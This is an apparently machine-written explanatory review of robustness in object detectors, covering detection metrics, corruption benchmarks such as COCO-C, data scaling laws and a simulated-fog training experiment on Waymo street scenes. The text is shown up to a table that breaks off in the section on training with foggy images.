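# How much training data robustness requires in vision systems

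## Detectors, changed conditions and how robustness is measured

An object detector is a computer vision model that lists the objects in an image, giving each a class name and a rectangular box around it. Driver-assistance systems, robots and medical imaging software use detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. People draw and name boxes on a large set of images by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its boxes agree with the hand-drawn ones.

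Such a detector works best on images that resemble its training set. Fog, darkness, a noisy sensor or an unfamiliar city all make the images different. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift, and robustness is the ability to keep working under one. Training on more images is an obvious way to increase robustness, but images cost money to collect and label, so it matters how many are needed for a given gain. That number depends on how robustness is measured. Several measures are in use, and which of two models counts as more robust can depend on the measure.

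### From boxes to a single score

For each object, a detector outputs a class, a box and a confidence between 0 and 1. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely that box matches the hand-drawn one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car's true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU reaches a set threshold. A second box on the same car counts as a false alarm.

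Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector found. A detector that reports only what it is sure of has high precision and low recall, and lowering the confidence it needs usually trades one for the other. Average precision (AP) covers the whole trade-off. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector outputs five boxes, here in order of falling confidence:

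| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range and 0.75 over the next quarter. The last quarter adds nothing, because the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for a detector.

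AP depends heavily on the threshold. If box 4 is the one 20 pixels off, it passes at a threshold of 0.50 but fails at 0.70, where AP drops to 0.50. The older PASCAL VOC dataset uses a single threshold of 0.50 (written AP50). COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If boxes 1 and 2 fit almost perfectly, the same five predictions score 0.69 under the PASCAL rule and about 0.58 under the COCO rule, so scores under the two rules are not comparable. Papers usually print mAP multiplied by 100, so 36.3 means 0.363.

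A shift can lower mAP by making the detector miss objects, raise false alarms, or draw looser boxes. The score does not separate these errors, although missing a pedestrian is worse than drawing a loose box.

### Corruptions, natural changes and worst-case perturbations

A corruption is a computed change to an existing image, such as added noise, blur or artificial fog. Its strength is known exactly, and the hand-drawn boxes stay valid because the objects have not moved. A natural shift is a change in the conditions under which a camera records, such as night, snow or a different country. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" only for test sets of unmodified images. A worst-case perturbation, or adversarial attack, is also a computed change, but a program searches for the one that degrades a particular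 model's performance most within a tight limit, often 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel.

A detector that withstands one kind of shift may not withstand another. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors under both corruptions and attacks. Detectors with higher ordinary scores also did better under corruption, but ordinary scores were at best weakly related to performance under attack. The comparison used each detector's score on its single worst corruption. These scores were all very low, so the data could hardly show whether detectors that resist corruptions also resist attacks.

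Researchers disagree more about whether corruptions can stand in for real weather. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) argued that they can, at least roughly, because a change in training that helped a detector against corruptions also helped it in snow, at night and in fog. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers (models that name the main object in an image without locating it) in 213 test settings, and found that robustness to computed changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. The detector evidence is thinner, because it comes from one detector design under three training recipes, and the fog was computed, so it would not count as natural by Taori and colleagues' definition. A good result on corruptions is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of robustness to real weather.

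Natural test sets also have a weakness, because nobody controls how severe the conditions are. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on clear-weather images from the driving dataset BDD100K. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The small drop in rain is weak evidence that rain is harmless, since many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. A version trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Scores can fall much further when conditions are combined. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*, tested Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, without further training on the driving images. Its AP50 was 38.9 on clear days, 29.7 on clear nights and 13.8 on rainy nights (some of the rain in that test set is rendered).

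### COCO-C and its sister benchmarks

Michaelis and colleagues made three corruption benchmarks for detectors, following a design that Hendrycks and Dietterich had introduced for classifiers. Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C are altered copies of the test or validation images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
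- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of every image. COCO-C has 5,000 source images, so each detector is tested on 375,000 altered images.

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the plain average of the 75 scores:

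mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Here P(c, s) is the dataset's usual score on images with corruption c at severity s. Dividing by the score on the unaltered images gives the retained share, which the benchmark's makers call relative performance under corruption (rPC):

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on any of the 15 corruptions, but they can use four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. The score is meant to show how a detector copes with conditions absent from its training, and the fog score no longer shows this if the training set includes foggy images.

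In the first results, from 2019, standard detectors kept only roughly 30 to 60 percent of their ordinary score. Faster R-CNN kept 60 percent on Pascal-C, 50 percent on COCO-C and 33 percent on Cityscapes-C, where many objects are small. The best model in the comparison, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 65 percent on COCO-C, but it combined a stronger network, a better output stage and additional training data.

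Newer measurements have moved less than one might expect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested seven conventional detectors on COCO-C as baselines for a new training method, and these kept between 46 and 55 percent. The nine text-prompted models that Feng and colleagues tested kept 42 to 67 percent on COCO-C and 63 to 75 percent on Cityscapes-C. A selection from the three studies:

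| Year | Detector | Benchmark | Ordinary score | Under corruption | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| 2025 | Grounding DINO | COCO-C | 48.5 | 32.3 | 67% |
| 2025 | RegionCLIP | Cityscapes-C | 3.2 | 2.3 | 72% |
| 2026 | Faster R-CNN | COCO-C | 37.6 | 17.5 | 47% |
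| 2026 | YOLOv8s | COCO-C | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% |

Two studies test Faster R-CNN on COCO-C with nominally the same network, yet its retained share differs by almost four points between them. Smaller gaps between papers therefore probably mean little. The text-prompted models retain higher shares and have much larger training sets, but their architectures differ too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of training set size from that of architecture. Separating them requires training the same network at every training set size.

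RegionCLIP's row shows how the retained share can mislead, since the model kept 72 percent of a score that was almost zero to begin with. The share can even rise while the detector gets worse in every condition. Faster R-CNN trained only on images repainted in the style of artworks kept 66 percent of its score on COCO-C instead of 50 percent, but its score under corruption fell from 18.2 to 14.1.

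The average over 75 conditions also covers very different cases. Scores fall fairly steadily with severity, as *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found for four recent detectors, but they also vary greatly with the type of corruption. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025), a version of Grounding DINO that kept adapting during the test scored 45.3 in fog and 7.6 under zoom blur, with an overall average of 24.1. YOLO-World, a fast text-prompted detector, scored close to zero under strong noise and pixelation in *VLOD-TTA* (2025). On pixelated COCO images alone, *Robust Onion* (2026) reports retained shares from 14 percent for the smallest YOLO-World model to 63 percent for a model fine-tuned on COCO. The size of the change to the pixels doesn't predict the harm either. Michaelis and colleagues point out that fog and brightness alter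 the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels and does great damage.

Later benchmarks extend the same design. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists versions for 3D detection (KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C) and for infrared cameras. It also lists COCO-CCC, which applies corruptions in pairs.

### Which of two models is more robust?

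A model with a higher ordinary score usually has a higher score under a shift as well, simply because it is a better model. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that removes this effect, and they proposed effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The function β predicts a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy. It was estimated by fitting a line, on axes stretched near 0 and 1, to the results of 78 classifiers that had no special training for robustness. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it does better under the shift than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

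Their example compares two models. Model A scores 0.80 on ordinary images and 0.75 under the shift, and model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. B scores one point higher under the shift, but A retains 94 percent of its ordinary accuracy and B only 84 percent. Effective robustness, ρ, requires a baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that typical models with ordinary accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 reach 0.68 and 0.80 under the shift. Then ρ is +0.07 for A and −0.04 for B. A has the higher ρ under any baseline that rises by more than one point between ordinary accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90. Someone who has to deploy one of the two models under exactly this shift should still pick B, because it is more accurate there.

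Other measures can change the ranking of models again. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the strength of artificial weather and lighting effects in small steps and recorded the strength at which a detector's output first changed. On average, this happened at 72 percent of full strength for Faster R-CNN and 43 percent for YOLOv5s. Yang and colleagues' test on COCO-C ranked the two the other way, with YOLOv5s keeping 50 percent of its score and Faster R-CNN 47 percent. Pettersen and Zhu used only 100 images and different effects, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their measure also compares a detector's output with its own output on the clean image, so a consistent detector scores well even if its original output was wrong.

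Retained share and effective robustness can also lead to different conclusions, as the 2019 detector results show. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), its ordinary COCO score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its score under corruption rose from 18.2 to 23.4. The loss stayed at about 18 points, but the retained share rose from 50 to 57 percent because that loss was a smaller fraction of the higher ordinary score. If we expect any detector to lose a constant 18 points, effective robustness did not change.

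Now suppose that the same rise came from more training images, with the architecture fixed. The extra data raised the absolute score under corruption by five points, and the absolute score is what matters for a car that has to drive in fog. The retained share also rose, but only because the ordinary score did. Effective robustness did not change, because the gain under corruption was no more than expected from the higher ordinary score. To raise effective robustness, the extra images would have to make the detector score better under corruption than other detectors that also reach 41.3 on ordinary images. The choice of baseline therefore matters. If a study trains one detector on sets of several sizes and fits the baseline to those same runs, the runs will lie close to the line more or less by construction, and ρ will be near zero however much the extra images helped.

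## How detection accuracy grows with the number of training images

On ordinary test images, a detector's score rises quickly over the first few hundred or thousand training images and then more and more slowly. A scaling curve plots the score against the number of training images, N, for a fixed network design. Researchers fit a formula to the measured points, mainly to predict how many images a higher score would require. The two common formulas can fit the same points about equally well but give very different predictions beyond them.

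### Two formulas and one extrapolation

The power law describes the error, which for a detector can simply be 1 − mAP:

error = a N^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited images of the same kind. Objects too small to recognise, mistakes in the hand-drawn boxes and the limits of the network contribute to it. The other term, a N^(−b), is the error that more images can remove, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. Each tenfold increase in images divides this term by 10^b, so b = 0.3 means that it halves. The constant a sets the term's scale. It equals the removable error at N = 1, but the formula usually fails with so few images, so a has little meaning on its own.

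The logarithmic form describes the score directly:

score = s + k log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in images adds the same amount, k, to the score, and s sets the height of the line. This form can fit well over a limited range, but it has no upper limit, so it must fail somewhere before the score reaches 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector scores 0.40 with 1,000 training images and 0.50 with 10,000, and that its users need 0.55. Under the logarithmic form k is 0.10. Half of that gain takes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as many images, which makes 32,000. A power law with b = 0.30 and c = 0.40 passes through the same two points. Its removable error is 0.10 at 10,000 images and has to fall to 0.05. One halving takes a tenfold increase, so the answer is now about 100,000. In general, going from error E₁ at N₁ images to error E₂ takes

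N₂ = N₁ × ((E₁ − c) / (E₂ − c))^(1/b)

The next table changes b or c slightly while keeping the score at 10,000 images at 0.50.

| b | c | Score at 1,000 images | Images needed for 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 101,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 160,000 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 72,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 263,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 60,000 |

At 1,000 images these curves lie within about two points of the first one, a difference that might well come from which images happened to be chosen. Yet the predicted number of images needed ranges from 60,000 to 263,000. Most of this spread comes from the floor, c, because the formula divides by the difference between the target and c, which is small. If c were 0.45, no number of images would be enough to reach the target.

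### Measured curves for detectors

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) provides the detection accuracy curve that covers the most training images. The images whose number varied were used for pretraining, in which a network learns to name what an image shows and its weights become the starting point for the detector. They came from JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million web images with automatic labels, about 20 percent of which are wrong. Sun and colleagues pretrained the same 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set. After each pretraining run, they trained Faster R-CNN on the same COCO images, which have boxes marking the objects.

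The COCO score grew logarithmically with the number of pretraining images, from 31.9 at 30 million to 36.8 at 300 million, so k, the gain from ten times as many images, was about five points. The scores on PASCAL VOC followed the same pattern. However, four sizes spanning a factor of 30 are too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve. This value of k also applies only to images without boxes, and the experiment gives no estimate of what ten times as many images with boxes would add.

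*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the driving dataset of the same name, compares three 3D detectors at several training set sizes. These detectors predict boxes with a position, size and heading in space. PointPillars uses data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, while OFT and SSD+3D use camera images. With only as much training data as the older KITTI dataset offers, PointPillars and SSD+3D scored about the same. With more data PointPillars was clearly better, and in the paper's main benchmark it reached an mAP of 30.5 against 16.4 for SSD+3D. (nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so these scores are not comparable with COCO scores.) Because each detector's accuracy grows differently with more data, a comparison at one training set size may not hold at another.

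In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended detector curves to much larger datasets. At the self-driving company Waymo, they trained 3D detectors of five fixed sizes, from 25 million to 483 million weights, on up to 51.2 million driving examples with lidar, radar and camera data. At every network size, more data lowered the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but the curves flattened and did not follow the clean straight-line law that researchers often report for language models. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested: an automatic labeller drew most of the boxes, so its mistakes limit what the detector can learn, and driving data are repetitive even across separate stretches of road. The curves show loss rather than mAP, and no fixed rule converts one into the other, so we cannot tell from them how many points of mAP another 50 million examples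 would add.

### An orchard task that saturates early

In *Deep Fruit Detection in Orchards*, Bargoti and Underwood (2016) trained separate Faster R-CNN detectors for apples, mangoes and almonds. They repeated each training set size ten times with different random images and averaged the results. The apple detector reached an AP of about 0.6 with five training images. The gains then shrank, and the last doubling, up to the full set of 729 images, added only 0.01.

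Several features of the task explain why the detector did so well with five training images. It had to recognize only one class. All the apple images were taken in daylight in one orchard, from a vehicle that drove close to trellised trees. The test images showed a different part of the same orchard block, so they differed little from the training images. Each image was a small crop with four or five apples, so five images contained about 20 apples. The scoring was also lenient, because a box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.2 or higher, whereas PASCAL VOC requires 0.5.

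In a narrow task, objects vary little in appearance, so a few hundred images can cover the range. After that, another apple image mostly repeats what the detector has already learned, and the remaining error comes from other causes, such as tight clusters of fruit and mistakes in the labels. In the power law, the removable term is then close to zero, leaving only c.

The mango and almond detectors had equally narrow tasks, but their last doubling of training images still added more than 0.04, which would amount to over 0.13 per tenfold increase. Bargoti and Underwood estimate that these two fruits would need about ten times as many images to level off. Almonds are small, and their colour and texture resemble the leaves around them. How early a curve flattens therefore depends on how hard the objects are to see as well as on how much the scenes vary. The flat apple curve applies only to apples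 in that orchard and does not show how well the detector would work at dusk or on another farm.

### What the fixed network and the length of training do to the curve

Keeping the architecture fixed isolates the effect of the data, but it also limits how much extra data can help. A network with a given number of weights can only represent so much, so once the training set is large, the remaining error may be due more to the network than to the task. When Sun and colleagues pretrained on JFT-300M instead of the usual ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, a detector with a 50-layer network gained 1.87 points on COCO and one with a 152-layer network gained 3. They also mention an earlier study in which detection stopped improving at 100 million pretraining images, and suspect that its smaller networks were one cause.

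The same effect is clearer in a driving planner, although planning is a different task from detection. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from a front camera image, the car's current motion and the intended manoeuvre. The error is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. The planner needed 8,192 hours of driving data to reach a certain error with an image encoder of 11 million weights, but about 3,000 hours to reach the same error with an encoder of 24 million.

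Li and colleagues found that enlarging their detector helped most on the smallest datasets, which seems to conflict with the other results. They trained on each example about once, so a small dataset also meant a short training run. Larger detectors may have learned more per step, which would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested this.

Pretraining tends to flatten the curve by raising its left end, where training images are few. A network that already responds to edges, textures and common shapes needs few images to learn what an apple looks like. Bargoti and Underwood started from ImageNet weights, so their apple detector trained on five orchard images had in effect also learned from 1.2 million photographs. Starting from a mango or almond detector instead changed AP by only 0.01 at five images. With a large training set, the choice between pretrained and random weights matters less.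 On the full nuScenes training set, PointPillars scored 27.6 from random weights and 28.9 from ImageNet weights. Anyone comparing the slopes of two curves therefore has to check that the models started from the same weights.

It is hard to compare training sets of different sizes fairly because the length of training can be matched by epochs or by steps. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of images. If one network trains on 1,000 images and another on 10,000, both for ten epochs, the second gets ten times as many steps, so part of its advantage may come from longer training. If both train for the same number of steps, the first sees each of its images ten times as often and may memorise them, while the second may still need more training when the run ends.

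Longer pretraining can raise detection accuracy a lot, even on the same images. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained on ImageNet scored 22.2 on COCO after three epochs of pretraining and 34.5 after 150. The second score is higher than the 31.9 reached after four epochs on 30 million JFT images. Sun and colleagues used four epochs at every JFT size, so their largest set also got 30 times as many training steps as their smallest. On the full JFT set, extending pretraining from 1.3 to four epochs raised the score from 35.0 to 36.8. Some of the five-point gain per tenfold increase in images therefore probably comes from the extra steps.

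Two other training schedules avoid the extremes. Naumann and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on the smallest set and two on the largest, so the number of steps still rose with the number of images, but less than proportionally. Bargoti and Underwood trained until the score on held-out images stopped improving. This comes closest to measuring how much a detector can learn from a given set of images, but it takes a lot of computation when there are millions of them.

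### Frames from the same scene

Both formulas count each of the N images as new information, but frames from the same video mostly repeat each other. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset and used it to study how dataset size affects 3D detection. The dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, which at ten frames per second is 230,000 frames. However, a parked car may appear in most of the 200 frames of its scene, in the same light and in front of the same wall. For learning what cars look like in general, the dataset is closer to 1,150 images than to 230,000, although changes in distance and angle make it worth somewhat more than 1,150.

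The way researchers choose their subsets affects the shape of the accuracy curve. A random tenth of the frames keeps about 20 frames from every scene, so even the smallest subset includes nearly all the variety of the full set, and the curve looks flat. A random tenth of the scenes contains only 115 scenes, and the curve rises for longer. The second curve is the relevant one for a company that plans to drive in new places. Li and colleagues limited the number of similar frames by taking one current frame and three earlier ones from each ten-second segment. Their logs held about six billion lidar frames, and they trained on roughly 50 million examples.

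Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, measured how redundancy in the training images affects self-distillation, in which a network learns without labels by matching the output of a second network, its teacher, on different views of the same image. The researchers kept the total number of image presentations fixed and varied the number of different images. They then froze each network and tested its features mainly on classification, so these are not detector results.

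The outcome depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, where each photograph shows something different, halving the set cost 4.65 points of accuracy at 100 million presentations. On 5.8 million Waymo driving frames, using fewer images made little difference. The effect even reversed on satellite images from the company Maxar. There a random 1.5 percent of the images, repeated about 260 times each, gave 92.2 percent accuracy against 89.1 percent for the full set at the same total of 200 million presentations. Barseghyan and colleagues propose a formula that allows for this:

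accuracy = L − A/C^α − D [log(1 + U)]^β [log(1 + R)]^γ

Here C is the total number of image presentations, U is the number of different images the network has seen, and R = C/U is how many times it has seen each one. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each dataset. The term A/C^α shrinks as training continues, and the last term changes with the split between new and repeated images.

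The formula describes the reversal but does not yet predict reliably. Barseghyan and colleagues fitted it on runs of up to 50 million presentations and tested it on longer ones. Its average error on the Maxar images was 0.9 points, slightly lower than the 1.2 points for a formula that uses only C. On ImageNet its error was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the simpler formula. The team trained each network only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The Waymo result still fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that a new stretch of road often resembles one already in their detector's training set.

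### Estimating how many more images a target needs

Labelling is expensive enough to make the estimate worth some effort. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, calculate that outlining every car in 100,000 driving images, at ten cars per image, takes between 170 and 460 days of continuous work. Their method starts from the images already at hand:

1. Train the model on up to ten subsets of increasing size and record the scores.
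2. Fit a formula to these points.
3. Solve it for the smallest N that reaches the target.
4. Collect that many images, retrain, and repeat with the new point added if the score is still too low.

One study compared four formulas for predicting how detection scores change as the training set grows. They were a power law, a logarithmic form, and two curves that rise and flatten, one based on the arctangent and one on an algebraic root. The tests included two detectors with fixed architectures, SSD300 on PASCAL VOC and the 3D detector FCOS3D on nuScenes. When fitted using half of the full dataset, every formula predicted the scores at larger sizes to within about 1.2 points on average. With only a tenth of nuScenes, the average error ranged from 0.8 points for the logarithmic form to 13.4 for the arctangent.

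Small errors in the predicted score led to large errors in the predicted number of images. For an image classifier that needed 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67 percent accuracy, formulas fitted on 600,000 images missed the accuracy by one to six points and the number of images by 120,000 to 310,000. The formula that predicts scores best can also give the worst estimate of how many images to collect. When fitted on a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent formula had the smallest score error of the four, but its estimate of the images needed was about 4.5 million, five times the true number.

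The spread was even wider for FCOS3D. Mahmood and colleagues took the lowest and highest estimates from a set of eight formulas. These ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the amount of data actually needed when starting from a tenth of the data, and from 0.56 to 27 times when starting from half of it. The true amount lay between the two estimates in more than 80 percent of cases, but such a wide range is of little help in setting a budget.

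Two changes helped a great deal. The first was to collect images in up to five rounds and refit the formula after each, because every round adds a data point closer to the target. The second was to aim slightly above the target, because the power law, the logarithmic form and the algebraic root usually underestimated how many images were needed. Mahmood and colleagues set the size of this margin using CIFAR-10, a small classification dataset. With both changes, the three formulas led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum number of images. Using the margin without multiple rounds risked collecting far too many. On PASCAL VOC, the power law's single-round estimate was already high enough, and adding the margin raised it to at least 6.4 times the minimum.

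These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. To save computation, the tests estimated scores from a curve fitted to a limited number of trained models. They also relied on the assumption that new images come from the same source as the old ones, which fails if a company trains on summer images and collects the next batch in winter. The target was usually an average over classes, and the score for a rare class, with few examples per thousand images, can be far below that average.

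In a follow-up, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of how much data to collect as a cost problem. The user states the target, the price of data, the deadline and the penalty for missing the target, and the method chooses the amounts that minimise the expected cost. On classification, segmentation and detection tasks, it missed targets much less often than plain extrapolation did, at a low total cost. The method accounts for uncertainty in the predicted curve, so a high penalty for missing the target justifies buying extra images in advance, but it does not make the curve easier to predict.

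Driving planners provide another test of extrapolation, since their datasets are large enough to leave the largest sizes out of the fit. Naumann and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to results from 16 to 2,048 hours of driving. They then used it to predict how many hours the planner would need to reach the errors it had actually reached with 4,096 and 8,192 hours. The predictions were 2,593 and 4,793 hours, about 60% of the true figures. For turns, a related formula predicted 2,789 hours when the planner had needed 8,192. The prediction for lane changes was too high, at 10,000 hours.

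When refitted on all the data, the formula predicts that reducing error by a further 1 percent would take about 4,000 extra hours of training data, while a 3 percent reduction would take 29,000 and a 5 percent reduction 273,000. The requirement rises steeply because the formula's estimated minimum error is less than 7 percent below the error at 8,192 hours. A small mistake in that minimum would greatly change the 273,000-hour estimate. In a driving simulator, the average distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, even though the prediction error kept falling.

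In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) did find that driving in simulation improved with scale, using about 447,000 hours of Waymo data. However, they increased network size and data together, and found that the network should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Their network also received the positions of surrounding road users as input instead of detecting them in images, so neither planning study provides values of b or c for a detector.

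## A fog experiment with one detector and five training set sizes

To measure how much adding training images helps in fog, researchers in 2026 trained a Faster R-CNN detector with a 50-layer backbone on sets of five sizes and tested each version in clear and foggy conditions. They used street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and simulated the fog.

The training images came from 270 daytime scenes in clear weather. Five cameras recorded each scene for 20 seconds, which gives about 270,000 images. The researchers prepared three versions of this set:

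- clear: the original images
- single-density fog: a visibility of 150 metres in every image
- mixed-density fog: a visibility of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 metres, with one value per scene

They trained the detector on 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each version and repeated every run with three random seeds, which makes 45 trained detectors. The test images came from 150 other Waymo scenes, also in clear, single-density and mixed-density versions. The score is mAP over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

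The researchers also trained a second, smaller detector, YOLOX-S, to see whether the results depend on the architecture. In an earlier version of the study, they did this only with the full training sets, but the current version covers all five sizes.

Both detectors started from COCO weights, so even the smallest run began with a network that already recognised cars, people and bicycles. The experiment measures the value of additional street images, not how many images it takes to train a detector from scratch. The images also come from a small number of different streets. If the researchers drew their subsets by whole scenes, the 10 percent set contains only 27 scenes.

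### What fog removes from an image

Fog weakens the light that travels from an object to the camera and adds light of its own. The standard formula for a pixel x is

I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = e^(−β d(x))

J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, I is its brightness in fog, and d is the distance to the object the pixel shows. A is the brightness of the fog, t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets how dense the fog is. Visibility, V, is the distance at which t falls to 5 percent. Solving e^(−βV) = 0.05 gives β ≈ 3/V, so a visibility of 150 metres means β = 0.02 per metre.

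Consider a dark car in front of a pale wall at nearly the same distance. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the difference between them shrinks to t times its original size. That makes t the share of contrast left:

| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.010 | 61% | 22% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 47% | 11% |
| 150 m | 0.020 | 37% | 5% |
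| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.01% |

An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels. Suppose the car and the wall differ by 100 levels in clear weather. When visibility is 150 metres, they differ by 37 levels at a distance of 50 metres and by five levels at 150 metres. When visibility is 50 metres, the difference falls below half a level at about 88 metres, and rounding can then erase it. More training images cannot help a detector find a car that does not show in the pixels. In the power law of the previous section, the error that remains with unlimited data, c, is therefore higher in dense fog.

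The scoring adds to this floor. The foggy images keep the bounding boxes of the clear originals, including those around objects hidden by the fog, so a detector loses recall when it misses objects that aren't visible. During training, the same boxes push the network to report objects where the image contains no evidence of them.

### Making the fog

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. The researchers estimated these distances with Depth Pro, a network that predicts them from a single image. On the older KITTI driving data, its estimates were off by about 15 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for an alternative that also uses lidar. But the alternative handled the sky and other areas beyond lidar range badly. At the measured speeds, it would also take 80 days to process 270,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with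 about 83 hours for Depth Pro.

The fog's colour also needed correcting. Taking A from the sky, as is usual, made the fog blue on sunny days, but real fog is close to neutral grey because its droplets scatter all colours about equally. The researchers therefore gave A the same value in all three colour channels and kept it within the range of brightness they measured in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images.

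Twenty-two volunteers compared two versions of 20 scenes and judged the new fog more realistic than that of an older simulated dataset in 93 percent of comparisons. But the fog that looked more realistic to people was apparently not better training material, at least at this scale. The researchers gave both methods the same distance estimates, trained detectors on each kind of fog and then trained them further on real foggy images. The mean score was 0.279 with the older method and 0.272 with the new one in mixed densities, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

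### More clear images and no fog in training

The simplest case is a detector that never trains on fog. Faster R-CNN scored as follows when its training set contained only clear images:

| Share of training images | Clear test | Single-density fog | Retained share | Mixed-density fog | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.269 | 0.213 | 79% | 0.203 | 75% |
| 25% | 0.297 | 0.224 | 75% | 0.210 | 71% |
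| 50% | 0.309 | 0.241 | 78% | 0.230 | 74% |
| 75% | 0.322 | 0.254 | 79% | 0.240 | 75% |
| 100% | 0.335 | 0.264 | 79% | 0.249 | 74% |

Training on ten times as many clear images raised the clear score by 6.6 points (a point is 0.01 mAP) and the score in single-density fog by 5.0, a useful gain. But the share of the clear score retained in fog was the same as before. Because the clear score was higher, the loss caused by single-density fog grew from 5.5 points to 7.1.

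The dip at 25 percent is probably noise. At the smallest size, the fog scores of the three seeds had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which alone makes the retained share uncertain by several percentage points and could mask a small trend in either direction. YOLOX-S started from a lower score but kept a larger share of it, 85 percent with the smallest training set and 87 percent with the largest. This rise is also smaller than the variation between seeds.

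None of these curves had levelled off at 270,000 images. On the clear test, Faster R-CNN gained as much from 75 to 100 percent of the data as from 50 to 75 percent, although the later step is a smaller relative increase in data. Most of the gain in the last step came from cyclists, whose AP rose by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 for vehicles and 0.4 for pedestrians. Cyclists are the rarest of the three classes and their scores moved irregularly from one size to the next, so the late rise is weak evidence that the curve is getting steeper. The experiment covers a single tenfold increase in data, which is too little to choose between a logarithmic curve and a power law.

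### Replacing clear images with foggy ones

Including fog in the training set raised fog scores about as much as making the set ten times as large. The next table gives Faster R-CNN's scores with the smallest and largest training sets.

| Training set | Share of images | Clear test | Single-density fog | Mixed-density fog |
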